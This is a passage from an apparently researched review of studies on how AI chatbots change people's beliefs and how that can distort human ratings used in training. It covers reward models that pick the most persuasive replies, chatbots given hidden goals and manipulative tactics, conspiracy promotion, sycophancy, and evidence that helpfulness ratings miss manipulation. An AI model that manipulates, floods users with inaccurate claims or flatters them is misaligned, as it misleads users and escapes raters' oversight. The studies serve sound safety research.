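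In PluriHarms, people with below-median inconsistency rated content about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Because this inconsistency was related to raters' standards, it is less likely to cancel out in an average than random inconsistency. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% is a warning for studies of rater change because it shows that a pool's verdicts can move substantially when its membership changes, even if nobody in it has changed their mind. It does not measure how many verdicts were wrong, since removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. The link with severity may partly reflect the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

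A rater can also be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test while measuring something other than what the developer intended. Anchor items can show whether that interpretation has changed, but finding out what it was originally requires other methods, such as interviews.

### What moves raters besides the model

Developers influence their raters too, sometimes deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points it collects or by how good its decisions are, and these standards can favour different routes when one picks up a coin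 while the other heads for the destination. The researchers tried to move people towards each standard without changing the rules of the game.

| Change to the procedure | People per group | Moved towards points collected | Moved towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score on that standard | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
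| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The third row is the closest to rater change, because people applied a standard they had learned in one game to another game with different scoring. This happened when the standard was points collected, but not when it was the quality of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate decision quality and then learning a new game exhausted people, and those participants did report more trouble focusing. The control group's choices also already fitted the decision-quality standard fairly well, which left less room for a shift.

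The wording result is weaker but more worrying for anyone comparing ratings over time. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes changed people's choices. In another version of the game, a question intended to encourage one standard significantly moved people towards a different one. The significance tests in the smaller experiments compared individual choices, and choices from ten people are less informative than the same number from hundreds, so the exact p-values may be unreliable.

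Knowing what the ratings are for can also matter. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200–300 participants, and the sums were between $1 and $6. People who believed their decisions would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained anything.

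The motive is unclear because the researchers did not ask about it. Kool suggests that people may have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers instead of thinking about the AI's future behaviour. Either way, the role of trainer changed how people behaved, without any influence from a model's outputs. A comparison would therefore be misleading if exposed raters believed they were training a model while fresh raters believed they were taking a survey. Raters who are new to one model may also have habits from training another.

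These results suggest how a study should handle other causes of a shift:

- **Practice.** The unexposed group can get equal practice by rating a similar number of outputs from the initial model. Nobody should receive feedback on the anchors, since that would teach them the answers.
- **Fatigue.** Tired raters may check less and accept more. Anchors should appear at random points in a session, and some should appear at the start of a later day. A shift that disappears overnight might be tiredness, though a short-lived effect of the model could look the same.
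- **Changed instructions.** A new rating guide can look like drift. If a guide has to change, raters can judge one set of anchors just before the change and a matched set just after it, so that researchers can measure its effect separately.

Selective drop-out is harder to prevent. Suppose there are 50 strict raters, who accept 20% of wrong answers, and 50 lenient ones, who accept 40%. If 30 strict and 10 lenient raters leave, the group's false positive rate rises from 30% to 33%, even though no rater has changed. Comparing each remaining rater's verdicts with their own earlier ones removes this error. But it excludes the raters who left, who may have been the ones the model annoyed or failed to convince.

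Replacing poor raters can cause a similar problem. In their smaller experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task or did not pay attention, and recruited others to judge the same pairs. This kept the items identical across groups, but if one kind of training was harder to follow, they could have excluded more people from that group and ended up with more able raters in it. Studies should report how many people each group lost and try to collect a final set of anchor verdicts from those who leave.

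### Records that developers rarely keep

A developer could look for rater change in its existing data if it knew who gave each rating and what that person had seen before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but less often identify raters reliably, and usually lack information about earlier content, workload and breaks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that widely used datasets also rarely contain a second rating of the same output by the same person.

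Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain from distressing material and poor working conditions makes raters favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Their argument is also relevant to changes that a model causes in raters. Suppose 20% of ratings come from affected people, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer a certain kind of reply. The overall preference for it then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not reduce this shift, and testing the reward model on further ratings from the same people would not reveal it.

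The paper is a proposal and reports no results. It predicts, for example, that a rater's preference for validating replies will grow as they see more distressing content, but testing this requires companies' private records. The planned pilot would analyse replies from three versions of a public model to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that raters' states caused any differences it found.

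The framework is still useful for planning a comparison, because it accounts for people who work under the same conditions and therefore make similar judgments. If n ratings come from one cluster and have a correlation of ρ, their number has to be divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

to give the equivalent number of independent ratings. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, one rating each and a correlation of 0.1, the data are worth only about 48 independent ratings. The researchers chose these values for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

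The same formula applies when one person gives many ratings. Suppose fresh raters accept 40% of the old model's errors and exposed raters accept 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, a study needs about 600 independent verdicts on wrong outputs from each group. If every rater gives 20 such verdicts, and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,740 verdicts, or 87 people. That is more than twice as many people as Wen and colleagues had for either task.

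None of the experiments described so far tracked the same raters' standards over successive rounds of training on their ratings. The month-long pilot in *Prover-Verifier Games* came closest, but its participants judged the earlier rounds first, which hid any change in their standards. Anthropic's roughly weekly retraining with a core of regular crowdworkers would have suited such a test. If those workers had also judged the same few dozen anchor items each week, a large shift in their standards would probably have been visible.

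## A chatbot optimised on measured changes of opinion

Ordinary training rewards a model for ratings, and any change in the raters is a side effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead optimised chatbots to change people's political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, they measured how far conversations with chatbots moved those opinions, trained a reward model to predict the movements, and used it to choose the chatbots' replies. Their experiments show that a system can use records of belief change to learn how to produce more of it.

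### Measuring the change

In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults used scales from 0 to 100 to rate three statements about a policy, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Each person then talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for one side, and rated the same statements again afterwards. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The studies covered 707 policy positions, balanced between left and right.

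A control group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation. Most of its members chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions, adjusted for their starting opinions. If average support rose from 50 to 61 among people who talked with a persuasive chatbot and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect would be 9 points.

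The 76,977 participants usually reported were 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part in more than one study. Random assignment keeps the comparisons within each study fair, but most of the people who returned had already talked with a persuasive chatbot. Comparing them with newcomers could show whether one such conversation makes people easier or harder to persuade in the next.

### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

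The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from the first study. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation supplied seven examples. From each example, the model learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

In the later studies, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies to each message. The reward model scored them all, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This is the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues used, repeated at every turn. This optimisation is fairly gentle, because the chatbot's weights stay the same and it can only send replies it might have written anyway.

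Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate the chatbots in 9,270 conversations. They chose conversations after which people's opinions had moved further than their starting views and backgrounds predicted.

| Chatbot | Effect without the reward model | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 |
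| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The reward model added 2.32 points on average for the two open Llama models. The smaller one became about 50% more persuasive, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points across the second and third studies. They gained nothing in the second, and the table shows their results from the third. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

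Imitation added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that a conversation could count as a success because the person was unusually easy to persuade, even if the chatbot said nothing worth copying. The reward model had the advantage of also learning from failed conversations.

### What was left a month later

The researchers asked people from the first study for their opinions again after a month. The table gives the effects for GPT-4o relative to the control group.

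| What people saw | Immediately | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation on one of ten issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Conversation on an issue from the full set | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Written message of 200 words on one of the ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 |

Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect therefore lasted. This is hard to explain as politeness towards a chatbot that people had talked to once, several weeks earlier.

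Conversation started nearly three points ahead of the written message, but a month later the gap had almost disappeared. The estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 points), so conversation may still have had some lasting advantage, but most of its extra effect was temporary.

This makes it uncertain how much of the reward model's gain would last. The follow-up covered only the first study, which took place before the reward model existed. That model was trained on opinions recorded straight after each conversation, so its training did not favour replies with lasting effects over those whose effects fade within days. A developer worried about changing raters' beliefs would need to measure them again later, because the immediate shift could be much larger than the one that remains when raters are working a month later.

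### More claims and lower accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added only 0.43 points on average, though a small average could include a large effect on a few susceptible people, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

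Strategies that produced more factual claims moved opinions further, by about 0.3 points per claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly found that the number of claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders and helped predict which humans persuaded best.

The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. With the open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points observed. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to the choice between individual replies, but the reward model probably also selected for something else, such as more relevant claims or better timing.

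To check accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of messages, and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. All 198 messages in the sample came from the August version of GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models' claims.

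Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with the reward model, against without | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models with imitation training, against without | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, against the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
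| Larger Llama told to use made-up information, against the ordinary evidence strategy | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Chatbots with this combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

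Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Telling Llama to invent evidence made it no more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction barely changed its accuracy. Across the studies, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that has to produce many claims gets more of them wrong, and people do not notice.

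### How a blind spot becomes a changed belief

The reward model learned what had changed people's opinions in the first study, and its choices then changed opinions in later studies, where people talked with different chatbots. It must have picked up tendencies that many people share and had before the optimised chatbots wrote anything. One of these is probably a readiness to accept claims that they cannot check during a conversation. That readiness is a fixed blind spot, but exploiting it changed what people believed.

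One of the two failures can therefore lead to the other, as with the tenant who learned a false rule about spoken promises. The tenant first accepted the rule, an error that a newcomer might also have made, and later rejected a correct answer because they believed the rule.

This case involves both a changed belief and an exploited blind spot, so a study that classifies it as only one will miss the other. Checking claims during the conversation would prevent both. Telling the tenant the correct rule a week later might repair the belief, but the tenant would be just as ready to accept the next false claim.

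Hackenburg and colleagues observed only part of this sequence. They did not ask people whether they believed particular claims, so the blind spot is inferred from the pattern of results. They recorded opinions only on the policy under discussion, so they could not tell whether people would also judge unrelated items differently.

### Scoring a change of belief against the truth

A change of opinion is not necessarily harmful. Whether Britain should accept higher prices to reach net zero has no correct answer to score against, and a person who comes to favour the idea more after hearing good evidence has not been harmed. To count a change as harm, researchers need to measure a belief that can be true or false.

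Conspiracy theories are a better test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and the person rated it again. The revised paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), adds a fourth experiment and brings the total to 3,996 people. It gives these changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the first three:

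| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the chatbot was about equally persuasive in both directions. A score that measured only the size of the change would treat misleading people and correcting them as the same achievement. Scoring against the truth separates them:

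gain in accuracy = |belief before − truth| − |belief after − truth|

The accurate belief rating for a false theory is 0. In the first experiment, people began at about 55. Those who heard the case for the theory moved to about 69, becoming nearly 14 points less accurate, while those who heard the case against it became 12 points more accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so in most cases it was clear that a lower rating was more accurate.

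Researchers need to score the belief a person ends up with as well as the chatbot's individual claims, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out the context. When the chatbot had to be accurate, only about 6% of the claims it made for the theories were false, yet belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points.

These experiments also come closer to the definition of rater change. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that people who heard a case for one theory became more inclined to believe theories the conversation had not covered, while people who heard a case against one became less inclined to believe them.

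In the first two experiments, people thought the chatbot that argued for the theory was more collaborative, made stronger arguments and told them more that was new than the one that argued against it. A system selecting for these ratings would therefore have favoured the misleading version. The revised paper is inconsistent about whether this holds across all four experiments. One pooled result shows better ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theories, but the abstract and discussion report better ratings for the one that argued for them.

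The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least in the short term. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have misled them and talked with a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that they had been misinformed rather than adopted new values, like the fooled patient who withdraws approval after seeing the blood test. But the correction was also a persuasive conversation with an AI, and an equally persuasive false one might have worked too.

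The experiments had no control group without a persuasive conversation. The difference between the two directions of persuasion, almost 26 points in the first experiment, is reliable because the researchers assigned people to a direction at random. Splitting it into a rise of 13.6 points and a fall of 12.1 assumes that beliefs would have stayed the same without the conversation, as they did in control groups in earlier studies of this kind.

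### From persuasion to training on approval

Neither set of experiments trained a chatbot on its users' approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model to predict thumbs-up reactions and conversation ratings, but only as extra tasks to improve its predictions of belief change. Their participants were not labelling outputs, and the chatbots had instructions to persuade from the outset. The result shows that belief change can be learned from data, but not that a model rewarded for approval would discover the same methods. Arguing with people who disagree might reduce the approval it receives, in which case training would discourage persuasion.

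A change in belief may also affect a rater's verdicts less than their private ratings. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, three of the four chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. The share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 points, and the rise was not significant for any of the three. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they privately find plausible, and a paid verdict could resemble either a public endorsement or a private judgement.

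All the opinions were self-reported, and some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same evidence-based persuasion task on 60 of the original issues and found that the chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it intended to persuade them. This chatbot made about 2.9 times as many factual claims per message as those in the earlier experiments, probably because the model was newer. The older results may therefore understate how many claims people now have to check.

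Effects outside a survey may be much smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions. This is reassuring about ordinary users, who can skim or ignore a reply. But paid raters have to read closely, often on subjects they did not choose, so their situation is more like that of the survey participants.

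## Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs, actions and tactics together, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. When a chatbot shifts someone's rating on an opinion scale, the rating alone doesn't show whether the person would act on the new view or which of the chatbot's tactics produced it. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning, for instance by exaggerating a danger.

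### Two kinds of chatbot and a set of cards

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three arms:

- **Explicit steering.** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
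- **Cards.** Participants did not talk with an AI. They turned over cards on the screen and read short arguments, most or all of which favoured one side.

The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to written arguments rather than the chatbot's whole effect. After at least five exchanges with Gemini, or after reading the cards, people gave their view again and faced two decisions.

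| | Question | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether to support a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a stable and a risky fund | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake an extra £1, which could double or halve |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

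The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards. They thought they were risking real money, so their choices are harder to dismiss as politeness towards the chatbot. However, the finance and health decisions concerned whichever option the person favoured in the end, so someone who resisted the chatbot and then staked £1 on their own strategy also counted as making a commitment.

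### Flipped and strengthened beliefs

The study measured belief change in one of two ways, depending on each person's starting view. People who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or already on the same side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

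Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 1.87 / 0.54 = 3.44

The shares who flipped were 65% and 35%, so people were about 1.9 times as likely to flip, not 3.44 times.

Sorting people by their first rating can create flips that nobody caused. This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes a constant rater seem to change when testers choose anchor items by their old scores. A person whose view hovers around 50 might answer 45 at first and 55 ten minutes later. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50, and the first and second ratings have a correlation of r, then

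share who cross the midpoint by chance = arccos(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.8, about 20% of people would flip without any persuasion. In the other group, the same effect moves people's answers back towards the middle and hides some strengthening.

The cards arm is a useful comparison because its members' ratings fluctuate too. The researchers grouped participants by a rating they gave before the cards or conversation. Random assignment keeps the arms comparable within each group, so chance should produce about the same share of flips in each arm. Among people who read the cards, 31% flipped on policy, 35% on finance and 46% on health. In finance, 65% of people who talked to the chatbot flipped, and without the cards arm a researcher might have attributed all of those flips to the chatbot. But no arm did a task unrelated to the question, so it is unclear how many card readers were persuaded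 and how many flipped by chance.

A cutoff also discards the size of each change. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while a move from 5 to 45 does not. The average change in rating, which Hackenburg and colleagues used, would include both.

### Results by subject

The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
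| **Policy:** flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
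| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to stake their bonus. In policy, both versions changed more beliefs and won more signatures, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. As in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, people's stated beliefs changed more than their willingness to act.

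In one health result, however, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did (50% against 58%). The researchers suggest two reasons. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The result therefore does not show that people's views on health are hard to change.

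Explicitly telling Gemini to manipulate made a significant difference between the two chatbot arms on only three of the twelve measures: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. But the arm with the explicit instruction was ahead on eleven measures and practically level on the other. With about 500 people per arm, the three-point gap in finance flips has a margin of error of about six points, so the instruction may have had a small effect that the study could not detect.

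The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, fewer participants in India strengthened their beliefs, but more made commitments. A developer whose raters all live in one country therefore can't assume its findings apply elsewhere.

### Manipulative language and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every Gemini reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the share of people who flipped did not differ significantly (49% and 46%, respectively).

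People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the cues was significantly related to what people did. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain because the checking model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Such errors would make a real link between cues and belief change harder to detect.

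Even so, the results show why a study of raters has to measure effects as well as methods. If a developer found manipulative language in a trained model's transcripts, that would not establish that the model had changed raters' beliefs. The model could also have changed their beliefs without such language, since Costello and colleagues showed that a chatbot can mislead people by calmly presenting selected accurate facts.

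Transcripts are still useful for finding out what a model attempts, and the researchers regard manipulation as a harm to people's autonomy even when it fails. Other tests measure only attempts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did so on extreme topics. These results reveal a lot about the models' safeguards, but they don't measure whether the models' arguments would convince anyone.

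In the policy studies, participants' helpfulness ratings would not have exposed the manipulation. The chatbot averaged 4.24 out of 5 under explicit steering and 4.25 under non-explicit steering. Participants did rate the explicitly steered version slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). Training Gemini on helpfulness ratings like these would have done almost nothing to discourage the manipulative version.

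### Recording belief after every reply

Measuring beliefs only before and after a conversation doesn't show when they changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people to report their belief after every reply. In most of the paper's experiments with people, GPT-5 had four turns to argue for or against a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid."

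A statistical method sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift that partly reversed. The method will divide any set of people into groups, and the researchers say that this split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. People's responses may therefore vary continuously rather than fall into two distinct types.

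Ratings after every reply could help explain a case like that of the tenant and the dog. If the tenant's belief in the false rule about spoken promises rose before the dog came up, that would be evidence that the earlier reply led to the approval. A final rating alone might not show this, because the belief may have partly faded by then.

Asking people the same question repeatedly may change their answers, for instance by encouraging them to stay consistent. The control group rated one statement while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This accounts for the effect of repetition on its own, but it would not show whether frequent questions make people more alert to an argument they are hearing.

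### Predicting belief change under hidden incentives

If software could estimate belief change from a transcript, developers would not have to question every user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was possible with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden incentive that could be harmful or beneficial to the user. Someone asking whether to start investing, for example, rated how much they agreed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk, both before and after the conversation.

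The researchers first tried existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language. Only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.14). The correlations for specific signs of manipulation or dishonesty were all between −0.05 and 0.04. These results, from a different model and different subjects, support the finding by Akbulut and colleagues. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies.

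Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's predictions were still off by 14 points on average. People's beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points, so always predicting no change would have been off by about 16.

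Such predictions are more useful for choosing which conversations to follow up than for measuring how much a particular person's beliefs changed. They also had biases of up to three points in either direction, which could hide a small difference between two versions of a chatbot or make one appear where none exists. The study did not check whether the belief changes lasted.

### Do simulated people change their minds like real ones?

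Replacing participants with language models would make these experiments much cheaper, and researchers already train chatbots on simulated users. But simulated users can change how the chatbot behaves and how persuasive it appears.

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini discuss policy with simulated participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the difference probably comes from how simulated participants converse. But they could also give Gemini more adversarial instructions when no real person would see the replies, which may explain part of the difference.

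Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. They then had six language models simulate each person, using that person's background, personality and starting view.

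With the real starting views, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards one side. But an unbiased average can hide large errors about individuals, and the models were wrong by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average on a five-point scale. They also shared several differences from real people:

- **More frequent but smaller changes.** Real people more often kept their original view, but those who changed it tended to move further.
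- **Fewer extreme views.** Most of the models placed too many people in the neutral middle.
- **Different views of what is convincing.** The models' rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with those of the people they simulated. Real people disagreed with one another too, so some of their rankings may be impossible to predict.

When the models had to estimate people's starting views from their backgrounds and personalities, all six failed to reproduce the final views. This is a particular problem for long simulations, because each simulated change of mind starts from the result of the previous one.

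Simulated people can also make poor arguments look effective. Moore and colleagues tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. It moved two kinds of simulated person further than GPT-5's arguments did, by about 8 and 10 points on average. On one statement about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated belief by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Training against such a simulated person could teach a chatbot to repeat itself, and the chatbot would then appear more persuasive when tested on the same simulated person.

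The team built an alternative simulated person that tracks several related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. It responded less to repetition than to GPT-5. Of six persuaders, the naive one ranked first or second with the ordinary simulated people but last with the new one. A language model judged the new version's conversations to be about as human-like as real ones. Its advantage over the ordinary versions was much smaller when the researchers compared it with real people's belief changes. Its error was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary versions, so it has not yet been shown to be a reliable substitute.

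Some of the evidence is favourable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found similar trends in participants and their simulated counterparts. Whether simulated people are good enough probably depends on what the study needs. A simulation could get the direction of an average effect right and still reward the wrong reply in training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

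Akbulut and colleagues changed Gemini's instructions but not its training. Their results show what the model can do when someone gives it a hidden goal, but not whether training on approval makes it change people's beliefs when it has no such goal. To find out, researchers would need to run the same protocol on two checkpoints of one model, saved before and after that training, and randomly assign each participant to one of them.

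Both checkpoints would need to be given ordinary instructions to help the user. No real participants talked with Gemini under such instructions, but some of the simulated conversations used them, and 1.9% of Gemini's replies in those conversations contained manipulative cues. Removing the hidden goal would also require different belief measures, because "flipped" has no direction unless the chatbot argues for a side. Scoring beliefs against the truth, as with the conspiracy theories, would solve this.

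Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the closest existing comparison, from a smaller version of the experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. These models differ in much more than approval training, so the comparison could not have isolated its effect. It could also have missed a moderate difference, because only 421 people were in the chatbot condition. If they were split evenly between the two models, the margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% would be about 10 points.

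A comparison of checkpoints would need to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 51% in the share of people who change sides, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per checkpoint, counting only those who could change sides in the relevant direction.

Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, so running the protocol on successive versions is practical. Other researchers could do the same with their own models, since *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the company has released the materials for the human studies. But developers do not necessarily repeat such tests for each new model. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion that the model is unlikely to reach the company's risk thresholds mainly on results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports additional testing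 only for cybersecurity.

The protocol would also need anchor items to detect rater change, because participants in these studies did not judge any other model's answers.

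## Flattering answers: ratings and beliefs measured in the same people

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave a chatbot a goal, such as winning support for a policy. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can arise without such a goal because people often reward agreement. It may also both exploit a fixed preference and change beliefs. Training can exploit people's existing liking for agreement, as it did with the simulated users who rewarded it. People who are told they behaved well may also become surer that they did, which is a change in belief. Several experiments have recorded ratings and beliefs in the same people, so flattery is the closest natural test of whether researchers can tell the two effects apart.

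### How strongly raters prefer agreement

An early analysis came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used choices that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made between pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

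P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

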